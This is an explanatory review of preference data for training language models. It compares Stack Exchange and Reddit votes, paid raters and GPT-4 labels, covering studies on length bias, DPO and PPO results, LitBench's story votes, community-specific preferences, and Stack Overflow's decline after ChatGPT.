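On Stack Overflow, the old requirement of 15 reputation points to upvote kept out most beginners, including many of the people who needed the answers. Experienced users are probably better at spotting a wrong answer, but they may not notice that an explanation is too hard for a newcomer. Downvoting required 125 points, which kept out even more people. A beginner who tried an answer and found that it didn't work could often only leave, without affecting the score.

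The public records do not show who cast each vote, so researchers cannot correct for the missing groups by giving more weight to people who rarely vote. Developers who hire raters can ask them about themselves and recruit more widely, but many do not. About 90% of the Mechanical Turk workers whose locations Burghardt and colleagues checked were in the United States, Canada or Britain.

### How paid raters compare

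Paid raters who see no earlier votes cannot be influenced by them, but they can still have position bias. When the Mechanical Turk workers saw eight answers without scores, they preferred those near the top, and when they saw only two, they preferred the second. A developer can shuffle the order for each rater so that position bias adds random noise instead of consistently favoring one answer.

Shuffling does not correct length bias, the tendency of raters, or of models trained on their choices, to favour longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* compares three sources of preference pairs: human annotators (WebGPT), Stack Exchange votes, and an automatic method called RLCD, in which a model writes one reply normally and another after being told to be unhelpful. The table shows how often the longer answer was preferred, and how strongly length correlated with the scores from a reward model trained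 on each source.

| Source of labels | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of length with reward |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators (WebGPT) | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Stack Exchange votes | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| Automatic labels (RLCD) | 63.1% | 0.67 |

The annotators had the weakest preference for length, yet the reward model trained on their choices had the strongest. One likely reason is that most pairs were hard for the reward models to learn from, and in the few easy ones the longer answer mostly won. The models learned to favour longer answers and did so too widely. When they were confident but wrong, they had usually favoured a longer answer that people had rejected.

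This carried over to the main models. PPO training with the WebGPT reward model more than doubled the average length of answers, and only 2% of the gain in reward remained when the researchers compared answers of similar length. For Stack Exchange, 53% remained, partly because those answers were already close to the maximum length. The researchers also replaced the WebGPT reward model with a simple reward for reaching a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% with the real reward model.

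The researchers also tried removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The WebGPT reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The Stack Exchange reward model's accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, so it had learned something from the votes besides length. A main model trained with this Stack Exchange reward model wrote much shorter answers, and AI judges preferred them to answers from ordinary PPO training 57% of the time. These results don't prove that votes are better than paid judgements, because the Stack Exchange set had five times as many pairs and technical questions may have clearer signs of quality.

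Raters can also miss mistakes. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions. They used the free version, then based on GPT-3.5, so that figure is now only of historical interest. Their experiment on how people judge such answers is more relevant. They recruited 12 programmers by word of mouth, 11 of them students, and showed them a human answer and a ChatGPT answer to each question without saying which was which. The programmers could search the web and run code, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or enter it into ChatGPT.

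The programmers failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of comparisons, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. In interviews, they said the answers seemed convincing because they were thorough, easy to read and well explained. A reward model trained on such choices would learn to reward those qualities even in a wrong answer.

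The programmers each got through about five questions in 20 minutes, or around two minutes per answer. Many Stack Overflow voters, by contrast, have tried an answer on a real problem before they vote. More time might help raters. So might more expertise, since six of the 12 programmers said they lacked it. But Kabir and colleagues found no significant relationship between a programmer's familiarity with a topic and whether they missed an error, though 56 rated pairs could easily be too few to detect such a relationship.

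## Fourteen preference datasets tested on the same model

Votes and paid judgements both have known faults, but we can't tell from these which source produces a better model. One way to find out is to train copies of the same model on different datasets and compare the results, as Ivison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington did in 14 training runs.

The researchers started from Tülu 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 already trained to follow instructions. They trained one copy on each dataset with DPO and tested every copy on 11 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and following instructions, and a model's overall score is the average of its scores in these six categories.

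Two of the datasets, SHP-2 and a Stack Exchange collection from Hugging Face, used forum votes. Ivison's team took 500,000 random pairs from each. Paid raters labeled several others, including HH-RLHF and Nvidia's HelpSteer. HelpSteer's raters scored several qualities of each answer, and the team averaged all the scores except verbosity to decide which answer won. Two datasets came from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers.

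The rest were synthetic. The most successful was UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored answers written by 17 language models. The team used it twice, once with GPT-4's overall scores and once with the average of its scores for separate qualities, so the 14 runs cover 13 datasets. The table shows seven results, including the better of the two UltraFeedback runs.

| Training data | Who judged | Pairs | Truthfulness | Coding | Safety | Overall |
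|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 56.6 | 45.1 | 91.8 | 56.8 |
| SHP-2 | Forum voters | 500,000 | 62.2 | 40.3 | 90.4 | 56.9 |
| StackExchange | Forum voters | 500,000 | 67.4 | 39.6 | 92.6 | 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF | Paid raters | 158,530 | 65.6 | 43.6 | 93.1 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | Paid raters | 9,270 | 60.3 | 46.5 | 92.5 | 58.0 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Site visitors | 34,269 | 56.7 | 37.7 | 58.1 | 51.5 |
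| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 69.3 | 45.9 | 91.9 | 61.0 |

Half a million pairs from SHP-2 raised the overall score by only 0.1, while HelpSteer raised it by 1.2 with less than a fiftieth as many pairs. But paid labels were not always better than votes. The model trained on StackExchange votes nearly matched the one trained on HH-RLHF and beat the models trained on two other human-labeled sets, PRM800k (56.9) and AlpacaFarm (56.2). The results don't include margins of error, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be chance.

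### What the averages hide

SHP-2's overall score barely changed because it gained 5.6 points in truthfulness but lost 4.8 in coding. The truthfulness benchmark, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and its score counts the answers that are both true and informative. On this measure, the StackExchange model beat the HH-RLHF model and came within two points of the UltraFeedback model.

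Both forum datasets lowered the coding score by about five points. This score is the share of problems for which at least one of ten attempts passes the tests. The drop is surprising, since Stack Exchange's largest site is about programming.

The Chatbot Arena data cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. This score combines a test of whether the model writes toxic text when given hateful prompts and a test of whether it refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Ivison and colleagues suggest that Arena's volunteers prefer more toxic answers. The volunteers may also have disliked refusals, even correct ones. The same data raised the instruction-following score from 44.2 to 50.7, a bigger gain than any forum or paid dataset produced.

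Scores for factual knowledge stayed within a point of the starting score in every run. Preference training changed how the models answered but taught them few new facts. Forum answers contain a lot of expertise, but that did not help on this benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions.

### Equal numbers of pairs

The datasets in the first comparison had very different sizes, so the team ran a second one with 60,908 pairs from each of four datasets, including Nectar, another dataset with AI-made labels. The team trained models with both DPO and PPO.

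| Training data | Overall (DPO / PPO) | Truthfulness (DPO / PPO) | Coding (DPO / PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 / 57.3 | 56.2 / 54.2 | 42.4 / 46.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 / 57.9 | 60.0 / 58.0 | 44.2 / 45.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 / 58.7 | 68.1 / 60.1 | 39.0 / 45.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 / 62.2 | 69.3 / 71.5 | 45.9 / 47.7 |

With fewer pairs, the StackExchange model lost its whole gain in truthfulness, and its score under DPO fell from 67.4 to 56.2. The HH-RLHF model lost more than half of its gain, while the Nectar model lost almost nothing, even though the team had cut its dataset from 180,099 pairs. Votes improved truthfulness only in large quantities, but the larger StackExchange run also had about eight times as many training steps, so the extra training may have mattered as much as the extra votes.

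PPO reversed the loss in coding, with the StackExchange model scoring 46.4, slightly above the starting model's 45.1. Only DPO trains the main model on the dataset's own answers, but the style of forum posts can't explain why Nectar shows the same pattern, because language models wrote Nectar's answers. At least part of the coding loss therefore came from DPO rather than from the votes.

Ivison and colleagues also trained reward models on UltraFeedback mixed with five other datasets, including 60,908 pairs based on StackExchange votes. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, the mixture raised the score on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two answers, from 61.0 to 79.8. But the main model trained with that reward model scored 61.6 overall, compared with 62.2 when the reward model was trained on UltraFeedback alone. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the mixture lowered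 the score on the reasoning part of RewardBench, which is mostly code, from 74.8 to 65.9. The researchers suspect noise in the StackExchange pairs, but they added all five datasets at once, so the results don't isolate the effect of those pairs.

### Why this is not a clean test of votes

Besides who judged the answers, the datasets differ in who wrote them and in the questions. People wrote the forum answers, while language models wrote those in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. Forum users mostly ask for help with a specific problem, whereas UltraFeedback combines prompts from several collections.

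To find out why UltraFeedback did so well, the team trained models on parts of it. Three parts had 10,000 pairs each, with answers from the strongest, middling or weakest of the 17 models. The resulting models scored 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5 respectively, so the quality of the answers made little difference. Training on prompts from a single collection gave scores from 56.7 to 58.9, but those parts also varied in size.

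These scores are all well below the full dataset's 61.0 and close to HelpSteer's 58.0, which came from a similar number of pairs. UltraFeedback's lead over HelpSteer may therefore be due more to its size and mix of prompts than to GPT-4 being a better judge than paid raters. Results from AlpacaFarm, a research project that released one dataset with human labels and another with GPT-4 labels, also suggest this. The GPT-4 version scored only 0.7 points higher, with twice as many pairs.

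The benchmarks may also favour UltraFeedback because GPT-4 made its labels and also judges the answers in AlpacaEval, two versions of which are in the instruction-following category. Without that category, UltraFeedback's gain over the starting model falls from 4.2 points to 3.3. That is still about three times the gain from the full StackExchange set, so the use of GPT-4 as judge explains only a small part of the lead.

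A cleaner experiment would have paid raters and an AI judge label the same pairs of forum answers without seeing their scores. Researchers would then train copies of one model that differed only in whose labels they used. Any differences between the copies would come from the pairs on which the judges disagreed, which the researchers could examine directly. They would need to run the experiment several times each with DPO and PPO to separate real differences from chance.

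Other studies have used parts of this design. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) keeps the prompts and the starting model fixed and varies the quality of the answers across five levels for each prompt. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) compares human and AI labels on answers from a single model. Neither paper includes votes in its comparison, which would be harder because newly generated answers have none.

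Some evidence suggests that votes and AI preferences would differ. For *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. They also asked language models to write answers aimed at four levels of popularity. For higher levels, the models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. On the real sites, popular answers differed from others more in emotion and memorable phrasing, and answers with more explicit reasoning tended to have slightly fewer votes. A formula that predicted the intended popularity of the AI answers failed to predict the popularity of real ones, with rank correlations between −0.10 and −0.04. However, the study measured how models write, and they may favor different qualities when they judge answers.

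### Checking votes against paid judgements

Rosset and colleagues compared votes with paid judgements on the same answers, but only for a few easy pairs. They showed paid annotators the top-voted answer and the worst answer to each of 134 Stack Exchange questions. The annotators preferred the top-voted answer 79.1% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 94.0% of the time. Agreement would probably be lower for answers with similar scores.

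The annotators may sometimes have been wrong when they disagreed with the voters. In another test, they compared top-voted answers with false ones. ChatGPT made each false answer by breaking a good answer into claims, corrupting each claim and joining them back into fluent text. The annotators preferred the real answer only 61.0% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 87.2% of the time. Style may explain part of this, since the annotators also preferred ordinary ChatGPT answers to top-voted human ones 57% of the time.

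The researchers mainly wanted to improve a vote-trained reward model by adding pairs based on stated principles. For relevance, an on-topic answer should beat an off-topic one. For groundedness, an answer that uses good evidence should beat one that doesn't, and for truthfulness, a correct answer should beat a corrupted one. For thoroughness, ChatGPT combined the two top-voted answers, and the combined answer should beat the lower-voted ones. Annotators checked each kind of pair, and the researchers dropped any kind where the annotators agreed with the intended order less than 70% of the time.

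The votes also determined how far apart the scores should be. For each pair of forum answers, the training loss was

loss = max(0, λ − (s₁ − s₂)), where λ = log₁₀(v₁/v₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the model's scores for the preferred answer and the other one, and v₁ and v₂ are their votes. For answers with 40 and 12 votes, λ is about 0.52. When the preferred answer's score is at least 0.52 higher, the loss is zero and the pair doesn't affect training. A narrow lead in votes requires only a small gap in scores.

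The team tested its models on AI-written answers to 500 difficult research questions, with at least three annotators judging each pair. A model trained only on votes agreed with the annotators 38.3% of the time, worse than guessing. When GPT-4's answers were paired with ChatGPT's, the annotators preferred GPT-4's 94% of the time, but the model agreed with them on only 28% of those pairs.

Adding off-topic answers to this model's training greatly improved its ranking of forum posts but lowered its agreement on AI-written answers to 34.2%. Agreement rose to 56.5% when the team also added pairs with ChatGPT's answers, and to 66.8% with all the principles, slightly above GPT-4's 65.4%. The votes-only model was trained without AI-written answers, so its failure suggests that a vote-trained reward model can do badly because of who wrote its training answers, even if the votes are sound.

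### When paid raters disagree

Paid labels also look more certain than they are. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets that had published only combined labels. Four people had judged each of about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, and three to five had judged each of about 12,000 in HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

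The researchers examined samples of these pairs to find out why raters disagreed. The most common cause was length, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Raters also disagreed about formatting or read ambiguous requests differently. For example, when someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other was 53, and raters differed on which was better. Mistakes in the answers played a part in only 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Adding more raters would not settle most of these disagreements, because people want different things.

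Reward models did not learn to recognise such pairs. One type, trained on average scores from HelpSteer2, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner and 1.34 points apart when raters had strong preferences in opposite directions. An AI judge had the same problem, picking a winner in 73.1% of the MultiPref pairs where raters agreed and in 73.8% of those where they disagreed.

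Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model that predicts a range of likely scores for each answer instead of a single number. They measured how well it told disputed pairs from the rest, using a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On MultiPref it scored 0.615, compared with 0.458 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and it was just as accurate at picking the preferred answer. The method needs each rater's judgement, which Reddit's net scores don't provide.

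### Tests on newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It used DPO to train newer models on five datasets, but none contained forum votes. UltraFeedback raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B by 1.3 points and that of Qwen 2.5 7B by 1.8. HelpSteer raised each model's score by less than half a point. TuluDPO, a larger mixture, produced the largest gains, 3.9 points for Llama and 3.0 for Qwen. An independent reward model's preferences matched only 70–80% of the labels in these three datasets, although some of the mismatches may have been the reward model's errors. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also reports a gain from the original UltraFeedback pairs, averaging 3.7 points across four benchmarks.

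The best newer evidence on votes comes from *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a project of Alibaba's Qwen team. The team trained Qwen 2.5 7B as a reward model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. On RewardBench, it scored 84.4 with Stack Exchange data, 77.0 with Reddit and 69.0 with Quora. Training only on Stack Exchange's mathematics site gave 83.3. These results suggest that the choice of forum matters a lot, and may help explain why SHP-2, which includes Reddit votes, did worse than the StackExchange dataset in the 2024 tests.

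The Qwen team then trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. Training on more pairs made the models better at spotting flawed answers and made the largest model better at recognising correct ones. It did not make any of the models better at predicting which answers people or GPT-4 would prefer in open-ended conversation. The models first learned to favour longer answers. Early in training, one model picked the preferred answer 82% of the time when it was longer but only 57% of the time when it was shorter. With further training, its accuracy improved when the preferred answer was shorter and stayed about the same when it was longer.

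Wang and colleagues also used the votes as a warm-up before training on other preference data, as Anthropic had done in 2021. They then tested how accurately the 72-billion-parameter model recognised correct code. The warm-up raised accuracy from 60.8% to 69.3% when the later training used about 7,000 HelpSteer2 comparisons, and from 67.3% to 70.2% with about 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, but only from 72.2% to 73.5% with a dataset of about 800,000 pairs. It did not help on every test, and it slightly lowered some safety scores.

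## LitBench: upvotes as judgements of fiction

Readers can't test a short story the way programmers can run a Stack Overflow answer before voting, so their votes only show what they liked. Those votes are useful for training only if readers share some taste that a model can learn. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) looked for this shared taste in r/WritingPrompts, a subreddit where users reply to story ideas with stories.

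### Building the pairs

LitBench's training stories come from an existing collection that ended before 2023. Its test stories are newer, so the AI models of the time were less likely to have seen them in training. The team dropped stories that had fewer than 10 upvotes, were shorter than 50 words, or were longer than about 1,500 words (2,048 tokens, the word fragments that language models read).

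The team then paired stories written for the same prompt. The winner's lead had to be at least 25% of its own score, so a story with 10 upvotes could be paired with a winner that had 14, but not 13. This means a minimum score ratio of about 1.33, much looser than the ratio of 2 that Stanford's team used to filter its SHP pairs. Under the timestamp rule, the winner also had to be the later story.

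The longer story had won in 65% of the resulting pairs. To keep models from learning to pick the longer story, the team sorted the pairs into 100 groups by difference in length and removed pairs until the shorter story won as often as the longer one. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

### How well models predict the votes

The best reward model, a Bradley-Terry model based on Llama 8B, picked the story with more upvotes in 78% of test pairs. A second type of reward model, which is given both stories and outputs "A" or "B", did about as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI judge without this training, scored 73%. To give the AI judges a fair chance, the team wrote six prompts, asking in three of them which story Reddit users would upvote, and used the one that worked best for each family of models.

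The "A or B" model's accuracy fell to 72% when it wrote out its reasons before choosing. It had learned to write them from explanations by GPT-4.1, which scored only 70% as a judge, so it may also have picked up some of GPT-4.1's preferences.

Fein and colleagues also trained 1-billion-parameter reward models on larger sets with less filtering. With 395,000 pairs and no timestamp rule, accuracy levelled off at 65%. With 1.03 million pairs that followed the timestamp rule but weren't balanced for length, it levelled off at 70%, and the model usually picked the longer story. These sets were 9 and 23 times as large as LitBench's training set, so more pairs did not make up for less filtering. But, as with Stanford's SteamSHP models, LitBench's test pairs had passed through the same filters as its training pairs, so the experiment doesn't prove that LitBench's pairs are closer to what readers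 prefer.

Models trained mainly on these votes still have the highest published scores. The table includes results from two newer papers, *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Source | Trained on LitBench pairs? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Wei and colleagues | Yes | 80.7% |
| Llama 8B | Fein and colleagues | Yes | 78% |
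| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Fein and colleagues | No | 73.1% |
| UltraRM 13B | Li and colleagues | No | 69.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Li and colleagues | As part of a mixture | 69.6% |
| Qwen3 8B before this training | Wei and colleagues | No | 68.8% |

The AI judges in these comparisons are old. Wei and colleagues list the same scores for them as the 2025 paper, and nobody seems to have published a LitBench score for a leading model from 2026, so vote-trained models may have lost their lead. A new score would also be hard to interpret, because a recent model may have seen the test stories in training, perhaps with their votes.

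The votes appear to help less when they are mixed with many other kinds of training data. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on 60,000 pairs that also covered code, mathematics, safety and general assistance, and its accuracy on LitBench rose from 62.8% to 65.7%. Wei and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model of the same size on LitBench and a small set of Chinese greetings, and its accuracy rose from 66.6% to 79.6%. The two groups also used different training methods, but the gap suggests that r/WritingPrompts users have quite specific tastes and that models do not learn them from general preference data.

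### Twists, jokes and literary quality

One objection to LitBench is that upvotes reward twists and jokes more than good writing, and some of LitBench's own evidence supports this. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that winners often had a surprising twist, a punchline or wordplay. One prompt asked for a story of up to 50 words with a twist ending. In the winning story, a woman sings to thunderous applause, then opens the microphone, pours out shampoo and washes her hair. In the losing story, Satan wins his long fight with God and smears God's blood on the walls of an asylum. Losing stories were often dry or confusing, but bad grammar was rarely the problem.

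In the published version of the paper, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) also trained a small network to find 32 features that differed between winning and losing stories, and had a language model describe them. Stories did better if they had witty or darkly humorous dialogue or commented on themselves, but also if they showed a character's inner thoughts or warm family relationships, which have little to do with jokes. Stories with long explanations of an invented world did worse. A simple model that used only these features predicted 61.2% of the votes, so they account for only part of what the model with 78% accuracy had learned.

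The team also tested its reward model against the judgements of crowdworkers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. The team then showed these pairs to 46 crowdworkers in the United States and Britain, with 10 to 13 judging each pair. The crowdworkers preferred the story the reward model had picked as best 56.4% of the time. The 2025 version of the paper reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these stories.

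This suggests that Reddit voters' taste is not unique to them and carries over, weakly, to stories by AI models. The effect is small, even though comparing the best and worst of 64 stories should have been the easiest case. The result also doesn't answer the objection, since crowdworkers may enjoy twists and jokes as much as Reddit users do. In a better test, editors or writing teachers would compare the original Reddit stories without seeing the votes.

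An appendix to the 2026 version comes closer to such a test. Fein and colleagues tried their best reward model on five existing tests of writing quality, which mostly use edited drafts by AI models. It scored 66.8% on one and between 47% and 54% on the other four, where guessing would score 50%. The low scores may reflect the voters' taste, or the model may be poor at judging AI-written text, as Rosset and colleagues' votes-only model was. Either would be a problem for a developer who wants to use the reward model to improve an AI model's writing.

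*Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team and the research group M-A-P, criticises LitBench for using upvotes as a stand-in for quality. The paper's own 1,800 pairs come from 11 expert annotators, who trained for eight hours and rated AI-written texts from "elementary" to "creative". The team removed texts with factual or serious grammatical errors so that preferences among the rest would depend only on taste. Four ordinary reward models averaged 52.7% on these pairs, and 14 AI judges averaged 53.9%. One model that reasons before it chooses reached 81.8% on the English pairs, but two similar models got only 57% and 63%. The comparison included no model trained on LitBench, so it cannot show whether Reddit voters and trained annotators like different writing.

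Some developers now use readers' behaviour for only a small part of their data. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 100,000 pairs of stories. About 6,000 of these pairs came from readership counts on the Chinese site Douban. Another 30,000 paired a human story with a version that an AI model had deliberately made worse, for instance by changing the ending. The reward model picked the best of four stories 75.0% of the time on the team's own test, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o. AI models had proposed most of that test's labels, though people checked them.

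### Votes as evidence of local norms

Another response is to accept that votes on r/WritingPrompts show what its users like, and to train models to take the forum into account. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) did this in *COMPO* for 187 subreddits about science, finance, history, politics, and gender and sexuality. They looked for forums that cover similar subjects but have different standards, such as r/AskHistorians, which expects sources, and r/History, which does not require them. They collected 1.37 million training pairs using the timestamp rule and a minimum score ratio of 2.

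The method puts the subreddit's name in front of each question during training, so the model can learn different preferences for different forums. In reward models, this raised accuracy by about one point for gender, history and politics, and hardly at all for science and finance. The gains were probably small because the question often reveals the forum. In a later analysis, the name helped less when a separate model could guess the subreddit from the question.

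The effect was clearer when the team used DPO to train models to write answers. GPT-4 judged which answers would get more upvotes in the relevant subreddit, and it picked those from the model given the subreddit's name in 55–62% of comparisons, depending on the subject. When the model was given the wrong name, its answers won only 41% of comparisons in politics and 48% in finance against answers written with the right name.

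The team also recruited people who resembled the members of eight subreddits. For r/AskWomen, for example, they recruited women who use Reddit. The recruits preferred the answers from the model given the subreddit's name 46.5% of the time and the other answers 37.1% of the time, and the rest were ties. The gap was largest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%, while results for the history forums were mixed. But the recruits were predicting how a community would vote, and 42% were new to the subreddit they judged. Agreement between them was only 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

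*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested whether existing models can already predict such local preferences, using 12,149 examples from 6,919 subreddits. In one task, a model read a description of a community, a post and about four comments, then chose the comment that the community preferred. The best of 17 models, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40.3% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Models did worse on small communities. Lin and Wei did not correct the scores for posting time, so some errors may involve comments that won because they were posted early.

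In another task, the models saw a post, its comments and each comment's share of the votes, and had to identify the community it came from. GPT-4o was right 84.3% of the time. It kept 92% of that accuracy without the votes, so it was mostly recognising communities by what people wrote rather than what they upvoted.

To calculate those vote shares, Lin and Wei had to estimate how many upvotes and downvotes lay behind each net score. Reddit shows the percentage of upvotes for a post but not for a comment, so they applied the post's percentage to its comments. If 80% of the votes on a post were upvotes, they would estimate that a comment with a score of 12 had about 16 upvotes and 4 downvotes. This assumes that a comment divides readers about as much as the post does, which is least likely for the most controversial comments.

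### What an average over communities loses

Kumar and colleagues warn that training on combined preferences can produce generic answers that many groups don't like. Suppose two communities contribute equal numbers of judgements on three answers, X, Y and Z, where Z is a bland compromise. People in the first community prefer X to Z 60% of the time and Z to Y 70% of the time. People in the second prefer Y to Z 60% of the time and Z to X 70% of the time. In the combined data, Z wins 55% of its comparisons with each of the other answers, although neither community likes it best.

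A reward model trained without community labels learns the average of the communities' preferences. Z beats X 40% of the time in the first community and 70% in the second, which averages to 55%. Z also beats Y 55% of the time overall, so it gets the highest score even though neither community likes it best. Training then pushes the main model towards answers like Z.

If the first community supplied three-quarters of the judgements, X would beat Z 52.5% of the time and get the highest score. The second community would then get its least favourite answer. Such imbalances are common in forum data. In Kumar and colleagues' dataset, the subreddits about gender and sexuality supply just over half of all training pairs.

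Treating each subreddit separately still combines the votes of people whose preferences may differ. Kumar and colleagues assume that a subreddit's members share the same preferences, because Reddit does not reveal individual votes. Researchers who can see individual votes find a lot of disagreement. *SlopBench* (2026) cites an analysis by Garbacea and colleagues of 115 people who voted on AI models' answers. On average, a person's own ranking of the models had a correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking. A different way of calculating the rankings gave 0.43, so the first figure may exaggerate the disagreement.

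Averaging helps when a question has a right answer, because it can cancel out the mistakes of individual voters or forums. Training a model to please one community can preserve that community's mistakes. Kumar and colleagues warn that such training could also teach the model the community's stereotypes, reinforce echo chambers and exclude members who disagree. A developer cannot tell from the scores alone when to average, because a forum that upvotes a false medical claim produces the same kind of data as one that prefers shorter answers.

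## Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Most of the votes in these datasets come from years when the forums were busy, but Stack Overflow is no longer busy. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and programmers can now get an answer from an AI model within seconds. The old questions, answers and votes are still available for training, but people now add very little to them.

### Counting the questions

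Figures on Stack Overflow's decline usually come from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for querying a copy of the network's database. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article on KIberblick, a German site about AI, reports the results of a query on data up to 24 October 2026. The daily averages are calculated from its monthly counts.

| Month | New questions | Per day |
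|---|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 | 6,683 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 | 3,637 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 | 578 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 | 134 |
| September 2026 | 969 | 32 |

The count for September 2026 is 99.5% below the peak. October had 808 questions by the 24th, so it was heading for about 1,000.

Press reports often give other numbers for the same months, mainly because the query leaves out deleted questions, so a month's count shrinks as moderators and users delete posts. For July 2026, PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gave 1,442, from a query in early August. A week later, the Chinese news site Huxiu gave 1,304 in *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026). By late October the count was 1,175.

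Much of the deletion seems to happen fairly soon after posting. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), using older statistics, gives 25,566 questions for December 2024, 43% more than the current count. simov-labs' *Data Intelligence Report* (2026), a hobby project that uses data up to 2022, gives 209,224 for March 2014, only 1% more than the current count. Comparing a recent month with an old one therefore makes the decline look slightly smaller than it was, as PPC Land points out. A post on the blog wiert.me links to a second query that includes deleted questions.

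Partial months cause larger errors. PPC Land's query returned 40 questions for August 2026 because the data covered only the first days of the month. The total for the full month was 1,019.

Neither explanation accounts for every difference. For December 2025, PPC Land reports 3,314 questions and Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reports 3,862, both below the later count of 4,166. For June 2026, PPC Land reports 1,076 and KIberblick reports 1,705. Deletion can't make a count rise, and users are unlikely to have restored so many deleted questions. Some of these figures are probably wrong or come from an incomplete copy of the database, but the decline is enormous whichever are right.

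Some new articles also use old figures. In July 2026, *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (The News International) put Stack Overflow's decline since ChatGPT's release at nearly 76%. That roughly matches the decline up to December 2024 in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, but by June 2026 it had reached about 98%.

### Estimating ChatGPT's effect

Stack Overflow was already shrinking in 2022, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate ChatGPT's effect. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) therefore uses difference-in-differences, which estimates an event's effect by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected one.

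One study compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two were mathematics sites, Mathematics Stack Exchange for university-level questions and MathOverflow for research. The free version of ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics, so it was not much of a substitute for either. The other two were the Russian-language version of Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, although people there could reach it through a VPN.

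In the six months after ChatGPT's release, weekly posts on Stack Overflow (questions and answers together) fell from about 60,000 to about 40,000. Suppose posts on the comparison sites fell by 11% over the same period. If Stack Overflow's posts had fallen by the same percentage, it would have had about 53,400 a week. The actual 40,000 is 25% lower, and that difference would be the method's estimate of ChatGPT's effect.

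The researchers did this for all weeks at once with the model

log(posts) = site effect + week effect + β × T

where T is 1 for Stack Overflow from the week of the release onwards and 0 otherwise. The site effect allows for some sites being larger than others, and the week effect absorbs anything that hits all the sites together, such as holidays. The estimate of β was −0.163. Since e^−0.163 is about 0.85, Stack Overflow had about 15% fewer posts than the other sites would have led one to expect.

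That 15% is an average over the whole six months, including the first weeks, when few people had tried ChatGPT. The weekly estimates of the effect grew until they levelled off at around 25% in late April 2023. In the team's preprint, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), the average is 16% and the effect also ends at about 25%. The averages differ slightly because the preprint used data from 2019 onwards and gave each site its own long-term trend.

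The method works only if Stack Overflow and the comparison sites would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT. They moved in parallel for most of 2022, and the results held up when the researchers allowed for different trends. The estimate may well be too low, because some people on the comparison sites used ChatGPT too. That problem grew after May 2023, when people in Russia and China got good models of their own and AI improved at mathematics, so the researchers did not extend the analysis. The 25% therefore does not include the much larger losses since then.

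The effect was stronger for answers than for questions. The estimated fall for questions alone was 10%, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

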